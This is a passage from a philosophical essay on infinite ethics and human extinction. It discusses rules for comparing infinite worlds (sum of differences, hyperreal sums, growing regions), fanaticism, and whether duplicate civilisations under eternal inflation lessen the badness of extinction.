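Worlds that contain both infinite good and infinite bad count towards neither probability in the first step. If the vaccine does not change those probabilities, the second step favors it, however unlikely the agent thinks a finite world is.

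The first step can make extinction matter far more than it does in finite calculations. Bostrom imagines that our descendants might discover physics that allows them to create infinitely many people in an otherwise finite universe. Extinction would remove that possibility, and under the extended decision rule even a tiny chance of infinite good outweighs every finite consideration. But extinction would also remove the chance that our descendants create infinite misery, so the result depends on which is more likely. The rule would also require us to destroy a million human species for a minute increase in the probability of infinite good, an example of what Bostrom calls the fanaticism problem. He also finds it hard to accept that the wrongness of genocide could depend on a small remaining chance that the universe is finite, or on a weak connection between our acts and infinite value.

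The reply also assumes that acts tie in the infinite case. If they do, the vaccine is at least as good as doing nothing in every possible world and better in some, which is a strong reason to prefer it. This reasoning no longer applies if the two outcomes are incomparable in the infinite case, because the vaccine is then not at least as good there. An agent with 99% credence in an infinite world would be choosing based only on the remaining 1%. That is harmless if the acts are equally good in the infinite case, but incomparability doesn't guarantee that they are.

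A defender could weaken the principle and say that an act is better if it is worse in no possible world and better in at least one. This gives sensible results if the agent considers one finite world and one infinite world in which no two outcomes are comparable. It fails when some infinite outcomes are comparable and others are not, as would happen under a partly successful rule for comparing infinite worlds. For example, suppose there are three possible worlds. Act A is better than act B in the first, B is better than act C in the second, and C is better than A in the third, while all other pairs in each world are incomparable. The weakened principle then ranks A above B, B above C and C above A, so the agent can't use it to choose among the three.

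An agent could instead ignore all infinite worlds, whether or not acts tie in them. Bostrom calls this putting on "infinity shades" and describes a case in which it goes wrong. A research council can fund either a group exploring a theory that implies an infinite universe or a group exploring one that implies a finite universe. Funding the group whose theory is true would do more good, and the first group has the slightly stronger application. A council that ignores infinite worlds will fund the second group, because it has excluded the possibilities in which the first group is most likely to be right.

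## Rules for comparing infinite worlds

An agent that takes infinite worlds seriously needs a way to rank them without relying on their totals. Philosophers and economists have proposed many rules for this. Most compare two worlds by working out how much each person or place gains or loses before adding anything up.

We can test these rules on an imaginary, endless row of inhabited planets, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, each with a future worth 1. Earth is planet 1, and its value of 1 stands for the 48 billion units of welfare in the earlier calculations. The pathogen reduces the value of Earth's future to 0 and leaves every other planet unchanged.

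| Rule | Without the catastrophe | With the catastrophe | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | ∞ | ∞ | none |
| Average density | 1 | 1 | none |
| Discounted sum (each planet counts half as much as the one before) | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| Hyperreal sum | ω | ω − 1 | −1 |
| Sum of differences | (compares worlds directly) | (compares worlds directly) | −1 |

The plain sum is infinite with or without the catastrophe, which is the source of infinitarian paralysis. Average density is the limit of the average over the first n planets as n grows. Without the catastrophe, the average is n/n, which is always 1. With the catastrophe, it is (n − 1)/n, which is 0.9 after ten planets, 0.999999 after a million, and 1 in the limit.

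Density still improves on the plain sum, because it would fall to 1/2 if the pathogen reached every second planet. However, Carlsmith (2022) notes in *A Stranger Priority?* that the average, like the sum, can depend on the order in which we count. If infinitely many people have welfare 2 and infinitely many have −1, alternating between them gives an average of 1/2, while counting three people at −1 for each one at 2 gives −1/4.

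### Subtracting before adding

The last rule in the table compares the worlds planet by planet and adds up the differences:

(0 − 1) + (1 − 1) + (1 − 1) + … = −1.

The result is −1 after one planet and still −1 after a million, and the order of counting does not change the full sum. The catastrophe therefore makes the world worse by exactly one planet's future.

Tarsney and Wilkinson call the general principle Sum of Differences. They use "location" for whatever carries value, which might be a person, a stage of a person's life or a point in space and time. One world is better than another if the differences in value at all locations add up to a positive number, or to +∞, in whatever order we add them. If they add up to zero, the worlds are equally good. If the answer depends on the order, the principle doesn't rank the worlds. Almost every proposal for extending the total view to infinite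 worlds implies this principle for some kind of location.

The principle assigns welfare 0 to a person who doesn't exist. Under that convention, the missing future lives count as a loss, so anyone who agrees with Roberts about people who never exist will reject it. They can still count the years of life that the pathogen's victims lose. The disagreement about future people is the same as in a finite universe, and assuming an infinite one doesn't settle it.

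A simpler response to paralysis is to ignore the world's value and consider only the welfare one adds or removes. Carlsmith finds this natural. Bostrom objects that it gives up the aim of making the world better, since people should still do good under it even when the total stays the same. Sum of Differences avoids this objection because it ranks the worlds themselves, and it ranks the world with the catastrophe as worse even though both totals are infinite.

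Discounting also gives a loss of 1, but only because Earth happens to be planet 1. The same extinction on planet 40 would be a loss of about 2 × 10^-12. In an example from Carlsmith, the only person in the world is happy, at level 1, and lives at the second location, so the discounted total is 0.5. Moving that person to the first location and creating infinitely many people at −1, from the fourth location onwards, raises the total to 0.75. It is hard to believe that moving one person could justify creating infinitely many miserable lives.

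Ord (2025), in *Evaluating the Infinite*, keeps the idea of a total but replaces the single symbol ∞ with the hyperreals, a richer number system that includes infinite numbers obeying the ordinary rules of arithmetic. The sum 1 + 1 + 1 + … has the value ω, which Ord defines by the sequence of the sum's running totals, 1, 2, 3 and so on. If planet 1 has value 0 instead, the running totals are 0, 1, 2 and so on, and the sum is ω − 1. Dividing by ω gives a refined average of 1 − 1/ω, which is infinitesimally below 1, so even an average can reflect one planet's death.

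Ord's hyperreal method needs a starting point and an order for counting. In his example, a stream of welfare 1, 2, 3, … is delayed by one period and becomes 0, 1, 2, 3, …. Its hyperreal value falls by ω, although all the original amounts are still there. Ord accepts this because taking one unit from every period would produce the same stream, and any rule that satisfies the Pareto principle must rank that as worse. Space has no obvious centre from which to start counting, though time may have a natural beginning, and Ord says his method needs substantial further work before it could apply to a physically realistic universe.

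### Adding up over growing regions

Sum of Differences often gives no answer when infinitely many locations gain and infinitely many lose. An example by Peter Vallentyne and Shelly Kagan, retold in *Aggregation in an infinite, relativistic universe*, compares two worlds. In the first, there is a happy life at every point of an endless row at every time from 1 onwards. In the second, there is a happy life at every point of the row at time 0, and nobody lives after that. Each world is better at infinitely many points of space and time, so the sum of the differences depends on the order in which they are added.

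Most people would still prefer the first world, since in the second every civilisation dies out after one generation. Vallentyne and Kagan get this result by starting from a point in space and time and adding up the value inside a region that grows evenly in all directions. If one world's total eventually stays ahead by more than some fixed amount, wherever we start, that world is better. Within a radius of 100 around a point at time 0, the first world contains about 15,600 lives and the second 201, and the gap widens as the region grows.

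In the planet example, any growing region eventually includes planet 1. From then on, the total for the world with the catastrophe is exactly 1 lower, so that world is worse. The rule works for places and times because they have a natural order, but people have none, since we could list them by height, age or anything else.

Frank Arntzenius extended the rule to choices under uncertainty by replacing the value at each place with its expected value. If a vaccine has a 90% chance of saving planet 1, the planet's expected value is 0.9 with the vaccine and 0 without it, so the vaccine is better by 0.9.

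The main problem with these rules is that they make the spacing of planets morally important. Suppose we pushed an infinite row of happy planets closer together, so that 11 fit where 10 had been. A stretch that held 10,000 planets would then hold 11,000, and longer stretches would gain even more. Under these rules, the improvement would outweigh any finite number of extinctions. Carlsmith points out that nobody would benefit from the move or even notice it.

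Relativity causes a further difficulty because the growing regions are circles or spheres in space and time together, and observers in relative motion disagree about distances and durations. Hayden Wilkinson's *Aggregation in an infinite, relativistic universe* illustrates this with Erid, a planet whose inhabitants will live happy lives at regular intervals forever. Visiting Erid rather than passing by would set the planet drifting very slowly, but nobody's life would go better or worse.

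To an observer at rest with the undisturbed planet, the drifting planet moves steadily away from any starting point. A region growing from that point therefore reaches the drifting planet's lives later, so the undisturbed world ranks higher. The drifting planet's inhabitants see themselves as at rest and would have seen the undisturbed planet as moving, so for them the ranking is reversed. No experiment can show which of them is at rest. If the ranking depended on an observer's speed, an agent could make an outcome better by accelerating, which Wilkinson finds absurd.

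He considers two earlier repairs. Cian Dorr suggested using regions that lie in the future of one event and the past of a later one. All observers agree on such a region once they have chosen the two events, but there is no neutral way to choose them. Arntzenius considered replacing ordinary distance with the spacetime interval, given by

s² = Δx² + Δy² + Δz² − Δt²,

where the units make the speed of light equal to 1. All observers agree about s, but the region within a fixed interval of a point stretches out for ever and can contain infinite value.

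Wilkinson keeps the interval and starts from a point in the agent's past. Each region then overlaps the agent's causal future in only a finite volume. The outcomes differ only in that future, so the differences in each region have a finite sum, and Erid has the same value whether it is drifting or still. This works in flat spacetime. Gravity curves real spacetime, but Wilkinson speculates, without a general proof, that a version of the rule would work in most spacetimes we might plausibly inhabit.

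The extinction of one planet doesn't raise this difficulty if all its effects lie in a finite region. Observers may draw differently shaped regions, but each series of growing regions eventually includes everything the pathogen changed, so every observer gets −1.

### When persons and places conflict

These rules must also specify which locations matter. The Pareto principle seems equally compelling for persons and for places, and we can accept both versions in a finite universe, but they can contradict each other in an infinite one.

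Suppose one person lives on each planet, at +1 on the odd-numbered planets and at −1 on the even-numbered ones. Now make two changes:

1. Every second happy person falls from +1 to −1, and nobody else's welfare changes.
2. Everyone moves to a new planet and keeps the same welfare. Infinitely many people are still happy and infinitely many are unhappy, so we can put happy people on three planets out of every four.

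| Planet | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | … |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | … |
| After | +1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | … |

Infinitely many people are worse off and nobody is better off, so the Pareto principle for persons implies that the world is worse. Planets 2, 6, 10 and so on have improved and no planet has declined, so the Pareto principle for places implies that the world is better. At least one of the principles must be false.

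Almeida's case, in which people leave hell for heaven one at a time, raises the same problem about whether to compare worlds by person or by time. Carlsmith discusses a similar case and favors comparing by person, because he thinks that agents matter more fundamentally than moments. Comparing by person isn't always intuitive, though. Amanda Askell describes two worlds with infinitely many islands and the same inhabitants. In the first world, three in four people on every island are happy, and in the second, three in four are sad. Because people live on different islands in the two worlds, the second is better for infinitely many people and worse for none, yet many would prefer the first.

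The two principles agree that the pathogen makes the world worse, if we count people who never exist as having welfare 0. The pathogen moves nobody from one planet to another, and everyone beyond Earth has the same welfare in the same place with or without it. The loss to Earth's people is also a loss at Earth's location.

### What the impossibility results rule out

Another attractive principle is anonymity, under which it makes no difference who has which level of welfare. Under unrestricted anonymity, two worlds are equally good if they have the same number of locations at every level. This can contradict the claim that extinction is a loss. Suppose the universe contains infinitely many living planets at 1 and infinitely many dead planets at 0, and the pathogen moves Earth from the first group to the second. Both groups still have ℵ₀ members, so unrestricted anonymity implies that the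 world is no worse than before, while the Pareto principle implies that it is worse.

The conflict remains even if the Pareto principle is restricted to cases where everyone gains. Carlsmith describes infinitely many people with welfare levels …, −2, −1, 0, 1, 2, … and supposes that each person gains one unit. Everyone is better off, yet the list of levels is unchanged.

Most theorists respond by giving up unrestricted anonymity. Carlsmith supports this with an example in which someone adds infinitely many people at welfare level −1 to a world that already has infinitely many people at that level. The number of people at −1 is still ℵ₀, so unrestricted anonymity implies that the two worlds are equally good, despite the infinite suffering added. Anyone who uses cardinal arithmetic to dismiss one extinction has to accept this too.

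But giving up unrestricted anonymity creates a problem. Carlsmith's people before their gain make up one world, and the same people after it make up a second. Suppose a third world contains entirely different people at the levels …, −2, −1, 0, 1, 2, …. It seems exactly as good as the first world and exactly as good as the second. Yet the second is better than the first, so these judgements can't all be right. One response is that we can't compare the third world with either of the others. According to Tarsney and Wilkinson, Askell and others have argued that any theory that accepts the Pareto principle for persons must accept a great deal of incomparability in practice.

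Weaker forms of impartiality are still available. *Maximal Social Welfare Relations on Infinite Populations Satisfying Permutation Invariance* (2024) studies one that keeps the ranking of two worlds the same when we relabel the people in both worlds in the same way. If the loss of planet 1 makes the world worse, for example, then so does an equal loss on planet 7. This form is compatible with the Pareto principle. Another form, finite anonymity, requires only that a world stay equally good when we swap welfare levels among finitely many locations.

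The economists William Zame and Luc Lauwers proved that even finite anonymity has a price. Any ranking that combines it with the Pareto principle either leaves some pairs of worlds unranked or is impossible to write down as an explicit rule. Ord's hyperreals show what this means. Suppose we must choose between a catastrophe that kills all the odd-numbered planets and one that kills all the even-numbered planets. The running totals of surviving planets are

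- if the odd-numbered planets die: 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, …
- if the even-numbered planets die: 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, ….

The second total is 1 higher than the first at every odd step and equal to it at every even step. To get a definite answer we need an ultrafilter, which classifies every set of steps as "large" or not according to certain consistency rules. If it classifies the odd steps as large, the second outcome is better by 1; otherwise the two outcomes are equally good. Nothing about the planets favors one classification over the other, and nobody can fully specify such an ultrafilter. Tarsney and Wilkinson think such a ranking would be arbitrary, and they take the theorem as a fairly strong argument that some infinite worlds are incomparable.

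Economists have also asked when a rule can give every infinite stream of welfare an ordinary number as its score. The answer depends on which welfare levels are possible and how strong a Pareto principle the rule must satisfy. *A Social Welfare Function Satisfying Anonymity and Almost Weak Pareto* (2026) considers a principle that applies only when all but finitely many generations are better off. A score can satisfy this principle and anonymity for the same sets of welfare levels as it can satisfy anonymity and a principle that applies only when every generation is better off. But neither principle applies to the planet example, where only one location changes.

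These results don't make the death of planet 1 difficult to rank. Every ranking that accepts the full Pareto principle for places must count it as a loss, even if the ranking leaves many other pairs incomparable. With Ord's method, the difference is −1 whichever ultrafilter we choose. The death doesn't count as a loss under the plain sum, average density or unrestricted anonymity, but each of these rules also gives no weight to other changes that almost everyone would care about. Knutzen objects that difference-based rules leave something unexplained, but these rules do at least show that an infinite total doesn't make extinction harmless.

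### Reasoning as if only the affectable part existed

An agent usually has to choose between risky options, so it needs to rank prospects, which assign probabilities to outcomes. Tarsney and Wilkinson extend Sum of Differences to prospects. For each location and each possible level of value, they multiply the level by how much the choice changes its probability, then add up the results. As before, the sum must not depend on the order in which the terms are added.

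Suppose planet 1 has a 10% chance of extinction without a vaccine and a 1% chance with it. The vaccine raises the probability of value 1 there from 0.90 to 0.99, which contributes 0.09. We may know very little about planets 2, 3 and so on, but the vaccine doesn't change the probabilities there, so they contribute nothing and the vaccine is better by 0.09.

This also resolves the earlier case of the agent with 1% credence in an infinite world. When that agent compared expected totals, the 48 billion units had no effect on the comparison. If it compares differences instead, the vaccine adds 48 billion units whether the world is finite or infinite, so the expected gain is 48 billion whatever the agent's credence in an infinite world.

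Tarsney and Wilkinson conclude that when an agent can predictably affect only finitely many locations, it can reason as if those locations were all that existed. Most proposals for extending the total view imply this. The case for preventing extinction is then as strong in an infinite universe as in a finite one. If humanity's future would contain more bad than good, the case against prolonging it would likewise be as strong as in a finite universe.

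There is good reason to think that we can affect only a finite amount of life. The part of the universe we can affect has a limited radius, and it is heading for heat death, a state in which no usable energy remains for life as we know it.

### Effects that never end

Schwitzgebel and Jacob Barandes challenge this picture by arguing that almost every act has infinitely many effects. Tarsney and Wilkinson discuss what they consider the most plausible way this could be true. In some versions of the standard cosmological model, random fluctuations continue for ever after heat death and occasionally produce a brain (known as a Boltzmann brain), a civilisation or even a galaxy. Slight changes in gravity or electric fields could influence which brains appear, so the pathogen might affect infinitely many future minds.

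If so, we may not be able to say that the actual outcome with the pathogen is worse than the outcome without it. Infinitely many places would gain and infinitely many would lose, in no regular pattern. Adding up the gains and losses over growing regions might not help either. If they were like coin tosses, the running total would go above and below zero forever, and the loss of Earth would only shift it by a fixed amount. In *Aggregation in an infinite, relativistic universe*, Wilkinson suspects that almost every practical choice leads to outcomes with infinite or undefined differences, which gives this worry some support.

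The ranking of prospects is more robust. Nobody can predict which Boltzmann brains the pathogen would create or prevent, so the probability of a happy brain at any particular place in the distant future is the same with or without the pathogen. The comparison therefore depends only on the known loss on Earth. An agent can have good reason to prevent extinction even if no one could ever establish that doing so made the world as a whole better.

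Relying on prospects has a cost of its own, which Wilkinson has proved in general form. In infinite worlds, two principles can conflict. One is that raising the expected value at every place makes a prospect better. The other is that a prospect is worse if it is certain to lead to a worse outcome. Consider a gamble with infinitely many possible results:

| Probability | Gain | Loss | Total change |
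|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | place 1 gains 1 | place 2 loses 2 | −1 |
| 1/4 | place 2 gains 5 | place 3 loses 6 | −1 |
| 1/8 | place 3 gains 13 | place 4 loses 14 | −1 |
| … | … | … | −1 |

Each gain is one more than twice the loss in the row above, and each loss is one more than the gain beside it. The gamble makes the world worse by 1 whatever happens, but the expected change is positive at every place: +1/2 at place 1, +1/4 at place 2, +1/8 at place 3, and so on. Tarsney and Wilkinson's rule doesn't rank this gamble against doing nothing, because the sum depends on the order of its terms. It does rank ordinary cases like the vaccine, where only finitely many probabilities change.

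### Predictable infinite effects

Tarsney and Wilkinson make an exception for acts that may predictably change the prospects of infinitely many locations. One example is Bostrom's case of descendants who create infinitely many people, which they might do by making new universes or by running infinitely many minds on computers that perform infinitely many calculations in a finite time. Preventing extinction would slightly raise the probability of this. These hypotheses are speculative, but it would be hard to justify giving them a probability of exactly zero.

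The comparison is easy if all the new lives would be good. Suppose that preventing extinction raises the probability of an infinite population at welfare 1 from 50% to 51%. Each location adds 0.01 in expected welfare, and the sum over infinitely many locations is +∞. Extinction is then infinitely worse than survival, so no finite benefit could compensate for it.

If the population would contain infinitely many lives at +1 and infinitely many at −1, the sum depends on the order in which the lives are added, and the rule gives no ranking. The rule also gives no ranking if our choice determines which infinite population comes into existence, or how equal its members' lives are. For instance, one option might give people welfare levels of 2 and 6 alternately, and another 3 and 4. Tarsney and Wilkinson point out that this difficulty may arise most often in choices that affect humanity's survival.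 A programme to prevent pandemics might change the probability of an infinite future, while someone's choice of breakfast probably would not.

The verdict on extinction is therefore secure only if these speculative effects leave our options comparable. Tarsney and Wilkinson think that infinite effects will either strengthen the case for protecting the long-term future or lead to widespread incomparability. They hope the correct theory will avoid such incomparability, but admit that nobody has found that theory yet.

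An agent's choice might also matter for infinitely many places without causing anything there. Under evidential decision theory, agents should choose the act that would be the best news about the world, whether or not the act causes what it indicates. If the universe contains infinitely many agents in almost exactly our position, our decision to develop the vaccine is evidence that they will develop it too. If one planet in a million is in this position and all such planets would otherwise die out, our decision is good news about infinitely many planets, and even the average density of value would be higher, by one millionth of a planet's future per planet. On this theory, a larger universe gives us more reason to prevent extinction.

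### Tiny chances of infinite value

The rule that recovers the finite loss from extinction can also imply that an agent should accept extinction. Suppose a physicist proposes an experiment that will certainly kill everyone on Earth but has one chance in 10^30 of creating a universe with infinitely many happy people. The certain loss is 48 billion units. The possible gain contributes 10^-30 at each of infinitely many locations, which adds up to +∞. On Tarsney and Wilkinson's rule for prospects, running the experiment is therefore better than not running it.

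This is an example of fanaticism, the willingness to accept any finite loss for even a tiny chance of an enormous or infinite gain. Tarsney and Wilkinson think that any theory in the spirit of the total view should be fanatical about infinite improvements. Carlsmith illustrates how extreme this is with a choice between two buttons. The first is certain to turn a miserable world into a utopia that lasts trillions of years. The second creates an infinite utopia with a probability of one divided by Graham's number, an integer far too large to write in ordinary notation. A fanatic would press the second button, even if it also killed a trillion children.

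Carlsmith doesn't think fanaticism is the worst problem in infinite ethics, because very large finite stakes raise similar problems, and people who accept fanaticism in finite cases can accept it in infinite ones on the same grounds. A fanatic about finite stakes can argue that no real choice involves such extreme stakes and probabilities, but this defense doesn't work for infinite stakes, which dominate a choice at any probability above zero.

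Carlsmith considers it implausible that the tiny chances of infinite good and infinite harm cancel exactly, because our evidence for different infinite possibilities is uneven. His example is that some religions promising an infinite afterlife deserve more credence than doctrines a philosopher has invented to balance them.

Another option is to limit how much value an outcome can have. Ord objects that this changes our judgements in finite cases too, since a new happy life would then be worth less if many people already existed. He suspects that the solution lies in limits on what morality can demand. It might be better to take the gamble, but permissible to refuse it. An agent could then decline the physicist's experiment, but this wouldn't by itself show that carrying it out is wrong. Showing that would require something like a rule against killing, or a theory of value that isn't fanatical.

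A theory could also avoid infinite gambles by going back to infinite totals and accepting the consequences. Carlsmith constructs a "four types" view that does this and is close to Bostrom's extended decision rule. A world with infinite pleasure and finite pain is worth +∞, one with infinite pain and finite pleasure is worth −∞, and one with infinite amounts of both is worth 0. Finite worlds keep their ordinary totals. If our universe already contains infinite pleasure and infinite pain, human extinction does not change its value on this view. But the view also assigns 0 to a heaven where infinitely many people each get a speck of dust in the eye once, and to a hell where infinitely many people each lick a lollipop once. It also fails to avoid fanaticism, as does Bostrom's rule.

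Carlsmith thinks that people who take infinite ethics seriously should mainly try to help civilisation reach a wiser and more technologically capable future, in which people understand these questions better and can act on the answers. That requires us to survive until then. He doesn't recommend looking for infinite gambles now.

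## Eternal inflation and surviving duplicates

Someone can accept that the pathogen makes an infinite world worse and still think it matters much less if copies of humanity live on elsewhere. One scientific reason to expect such copies is eternal inflation, the theory that rapid cosmic expansion never ends everywhere at once and keeps producing new regions like ours.

### How inflation could go on forever

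In *Philosophical Implications of Inflationary Cosmology*, Knobe, Olum and Vilenkin attribute inflation to "false vacuum", a very high-energy form of matter whose strongly repulsive gravity makes space expand extremely fast. False vacuum is unstable. When it decays into ordinary vacuum, inflation ends in that region and hot matter fills it. This decay is the Big Bang for anyone who later lives there.

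The decay happens at random, so inflation stops at different times in different places, and the remaining false vacuum keeps expanding. Suppose that in each short interval the false vacuum doubles in width, which multiplies its volume by eight, and half of that volume then decays. The amount of false vacuum grows fourfold in each interval and about a millionfold in ten. Inflation would die out only if more than seven-eighths of the volume decayed in each interval. According to Knobe and colleagues, expansion outpaces decay in practically all models.

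Regions where inflation has ended are called island universes. Seen from outside, an island universe keeps growing at its edge as more of the surrounding false vacuum decays. Its inhabitants measure time from the end of inflation wherever they are, so for them all these decays happen at one moment, the Big Bang. Space at that moment is infinite for them, even if the whole universe is finite at each moment of outside time. A single island universe therefore contains infinitely many galaxies.

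Eternal inflation is still disputed in 2026. Measurements of the microwave background fit inflation well, but they reflect only its last stage in our own region. Whether it continues elsewhere depends on how the energy that drives it behaves under conditions nobody has observed, and physicists can construct models in which it stops everywhere. Recent surveys slightly favor open space, but that doesn't settle the question. Some versions of eternal inflation imply that an island universe is open inside, but the curvature could be far too small to measure, and open space has other possible explanations.

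Duplicates don't require eternal inflation, however. Tegmark (2003) argues in *Parallel Universes* that they would exist in any infinite space with matter spread fairly evenly through it. Eternal inflation matters because it would explain why space is infinite, whereas otherwise we would have to assume that space is infinite.

### Why histories would repeat

Infinite space alone does not imply repetition, since every planet might have a unique history. Garriga and Vilenkin, in *Many worlds in one*, argue that there are too few possible histories for every planet to have its own. They consider the histories of regions the size of our observable universe, from about 400,000 years after the Big Bang, when light could first travel freely, to the present.

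1. Divide the region's space and time into small cells, and the possible values of each physical quantity into ranges, or bins. A history states which bin each quantity falls into in each cell.
2. In classical physics, we could make the cells and bins as small as we liked, so there would be infinitely many histories. In quantum mechanics, histories that are too similar interfere with each other and don't count as separate alternatives. This limits how small the cells and bins can usefully be.
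3. A finite region over a finite time therefore has a finite number of cells, N_c, and a finite number of bins, N_b. For a single quantity, the number of histories is N_b multiplied by itself N_c times. With three cells and two bins, for example, there are eight histories.
4. An island universe contains infinitely many such regions, which develop independently. Every history that the conservation laws allow has some probability above zero in each region, so with probability one it occurs infinitely many times.

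The fourth step requires the regions to be independent. If finitely many histories fill infinitely many regions, at least one history must repeat, but ours could still occur only once. If the regions are independent, our history also repeats infinitely often, just as every face comes up infinitely often in an endless series of fair dice throws.

Garriga and Vilenkin first estimate the number of histories using the smallest cells that could make physical sense, which are one Planck length wide, or about 10^-33 centimetres. The region then contains about 10^244 cells, and the natural logarithm of the number of histories is at most about 10^244. They consider this a gross overestimate. Atom-sized cells are about 10^25 times wider in each of the four dimensions, which reduces the number of cells by a factor of about 10^100, to below 10^150. An earlier draft by Knobe and colleagues gives the number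 of histories as 10^(10^150).

Tegmark estimates how far away the nearest duplicates are.

| What is duplicated | Distance in metres |
|---|---|
| You | 10^(10^29) |
| Everything within 100 light years of Earth | 10^(10^91) |
| The whole observable universe | 10^(10^115) |

For the last row, Tegmark calculates that a region the size of the observable universe has room for about 10^115 protons at temperatures below 100 million degrees. Each proton's place can be full or empty, which gives 2^(10^115) arrangements. You would have to search roughly that many regions to find a match, and the distance to it scales as the cube root of the volume searched. Taking the cube root barely affects a number this large, and neither does the choice between metres and light years. Garriga and Vilenkin's number is larger because they count whole histories rather than arrangements at one moment. Tegmark adds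 that your nearest duplicate is probably much closer than the table suggests, because planet formation and evolution make creatures like you more likely than random arrangements of matter would.

The edge of the affectable universe is only about 1.6 × 10^26 metres away. If cosmic expansion keeps accelerating, nobody from Earth will ever meet or hear from a duplicate at distances like those in the table.

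Soler Gil and Alfonseca (2013), in *About the Infinite Repetition of Histories in Space*, reply that each step of Garriga and Vilenkin's argument is doubtful and that the conclusion requires all of them. They are right that infinite space is a conjecture and that physicists disagree about the interpretation of quantum mechanics on which the argument relies. Their objections about gravity are less convincing. Because gravity allows matter to become arbitrarily dense, as it may inside black holes, Garriga and Vilenkin put all extreme densities into one bin, since no observer could tell them apart. Soler Gil and Alfonseca object that every history passed through the Big Bang, where densities may have been infinite, and that Earth orbits a black hole at the centre of the Milky Way. But Garriga and Vilenkin start their histories well after the Big Bang, and Earth's orbit depends on the black hole's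 mass, whatever its interior is like.

Soler Gil and Alfonseca also suggest that the number of possible histories might grow without limit as the universe expands. But the number would be finite over any finite period, so a duplicate could still match humanity's past and survive for another billion years.

Soler Gil and Alfonseca have a stronger case against an older argument by George Ellis and Geoffrey Brundrit, based on classical physics. Classical histories form a continuum, which is a larger infinity than the number of planets, so every planet could have a different history. That undermines the case for exact duplicates, but near-duplicates require only that histories close to ours have a probability above zero. Soler Gil and Alfonseca argue that this probability is zero because those histories fill a finite part of an infinite space of possibilities. This would follow if all parts of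 that space were equally likely, but they need not be. A bell curve, for example, extends over an infinite line and still gives every short stretch of it some probability.

Garriga and Vilenkin call their argument plausible but far from a rigorous proof, which seems fair. Near-duplicates of humanity are very likely if space is infinite, matter is evenly spread and regions are independent. Exact duplicates also require the claim about quantum histories. Anyone who takes comfort in duplicates probably doesn't need them to be exact, since a civilisation that differed from ours by the position of one grain of sand would presumably be just as comforting.

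### How many of the duplicates survive

If every possible history occurs, some duplicates of humanity escape the pathogen. Garriga and Vilenkin point out that infinitely many civilisations outlast any given period, because random fluctuations could keep a few supplied with energy even after the stars have died. Infinitely many others die early, so we can't tell by counting which group is more common.

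Within one island universe, there is a reasonable way to define how common something is. Knobe and colleagues take the share of planets with life inside a sphere and use the limit this share approaches as the sphere grows, which is the same wherever the sphere is centred. A rule that gives shares or weights to the parts of an infinite collection is called a measure. No comparable rule has won general acceptance for the whole of an eternally inflating spacetime, and finding one is called the measure problem.

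The measure problem arises because new regions form at an ever-increasing rate. Suppose twice as many civilisations begin in each period as in the period before, and half of them last one period while the other half last ten. If we follow all the civilisations that began in the same period, 50% are short-lived. If we instead count all the civilisations that have ended by some late time, about 99.8% were short-lived, because most of the long-lived ones began recently and still exist. Choosing a later time leaves this share about the same, since recent civilisations always outnumber all the earlier ones. In eternal inflation, the number of regions can grow far faster than this, and physicists have many ways to cut off the spacetime before counting, which can give very different shares.

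Someone who finds it comforting that most copies of humanity survive therefore needs a measure, and has to defend it against measures that give a different answer. The weaker claim that some copies survive doesn't need a measure, and neither does adding up the differences that the pathogen makes on Earth.

Knobe and colleagues use frequencies within an island universe to argue for what they call universal doomsday. They assume that we should reason as if we were randomly chosen from all the people in all civilisations. If long-lived civilisations were common, almost everyone would live late in one of them, but we are among the first hundred billion or so people in ours. Suppose short-lived civilisations contain 10^11 people and long-lived ones 10^15, and that we initially think only 1% are short-lived. An early place in the birth order is 10,000 times more likely in any given short-lived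 civilisation, so we should raise the 1% to about 99%. Our own civilisation is then as likely to be short-lived as others like it, and our place in the birth order gives no further reason to fear for Earth in particular. On this argument, we should worry more about dangers common to civilisations everywhere, but no more than before about dangers peculiar to us. In their example, we should worry more that planetary systems like ours contain many undetected asteroids, but not that one specific asteroid is on course for Earth. The argument fails if one's own existence is evidence for a universe with more observers, a controversial assumption that Knobe and colleagues set aside. If they are right, almost all our duplicates die out early too, though infinitely many still survive.

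### What people care about when they fear extinction

Garriga and Vilenkin argue that duplicates make it "rather pointless" for a dying civilisation to send durable messages into newly inflating regions to preserve its wisdom for later civilisations. They reason that infinitely many copies of any possible message will be received anyway, some of them produced by chance.

This is true only if all that matters is that the words turn up somewhere. Someone who writes to her grandchildren wants them to receive her letter, and identical letters on other planets do not fulfill that wish. Chance would also produce nonsensical messages at a much higher rate, as Garriga and Vilenkin acknowledge, so a reader would have no reason to trust a message that arose this way.

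Knobe and colleagues make the general point by separating four kinds of concern.

Some concerns are about oneself. A woman who wants to go jogging wants to go herself, and it makes no difference to her that infinitely many women just like her will go. In the same way, a person who wants to survive the pathogen does not get what they want if only someone similar survives.

Other concerns are about particular people or things. A father who sees his daughter crying wants to comfort her, and learning that infinitely many identical girls are crying elsewhere gives him no reason to find comforting her less important. The same is true of people who love a particular city or institution and want it to outlast them.

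An infinite universe poses more of a problem for someone who cares about a total. Someone who donates to a bird charity to increase the number of goldfinches in the universe can't succeed if there are already infinitely many. Knobe and colleagues suggest that such a person should ask whether they ever really cared about the total. It may be enough to add some happiness without taking any away, or to increase the amount "around here". Knobe and colleagues favor modifying the total view so that an agent who makes a finite group happier and affects nobody else has done the right thing. Adding up differences gives the same result.

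Duplicates most undermine concerns about uniqueness. A collector may prize a painting because they believe nothing like it exists anywhere, but in an infinite universe of this kind that belief is false. Many people similarly fear that if humanity died out, the universe would no longer contain anything like us. According to Knobe and colleagues, this fear is mistaken, because infinitely many civilisations exactly like ours would continue. They conclude that our attitude to extinction is a mixture of concerns, some of which should change if eternal inflation is true, but they leave open how much the attitude should change overall.

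They also ask whether the collector needs the painting to be unique in the whole universe, or only within, say, 10^100 parsecs. Uniqueness within the smaller region seems to be enough for most purposes. People value rare things partly because nobody can replace them, and a copy that no one can ever reach can't serve as a replacement.

### Whether the last eight billion matter more

We seem to care so much about the last members of a species because they are unique. Most people would do far more to save the last fifty tigers than to save fifty out of a hundred thousand. If the same is true of humans, saving the last eight billion people should matter more than saving eight billion out of an infinite number. In an infinite universe, the people on Earth are never the last, so preventing their extinction would be less important than it appears.

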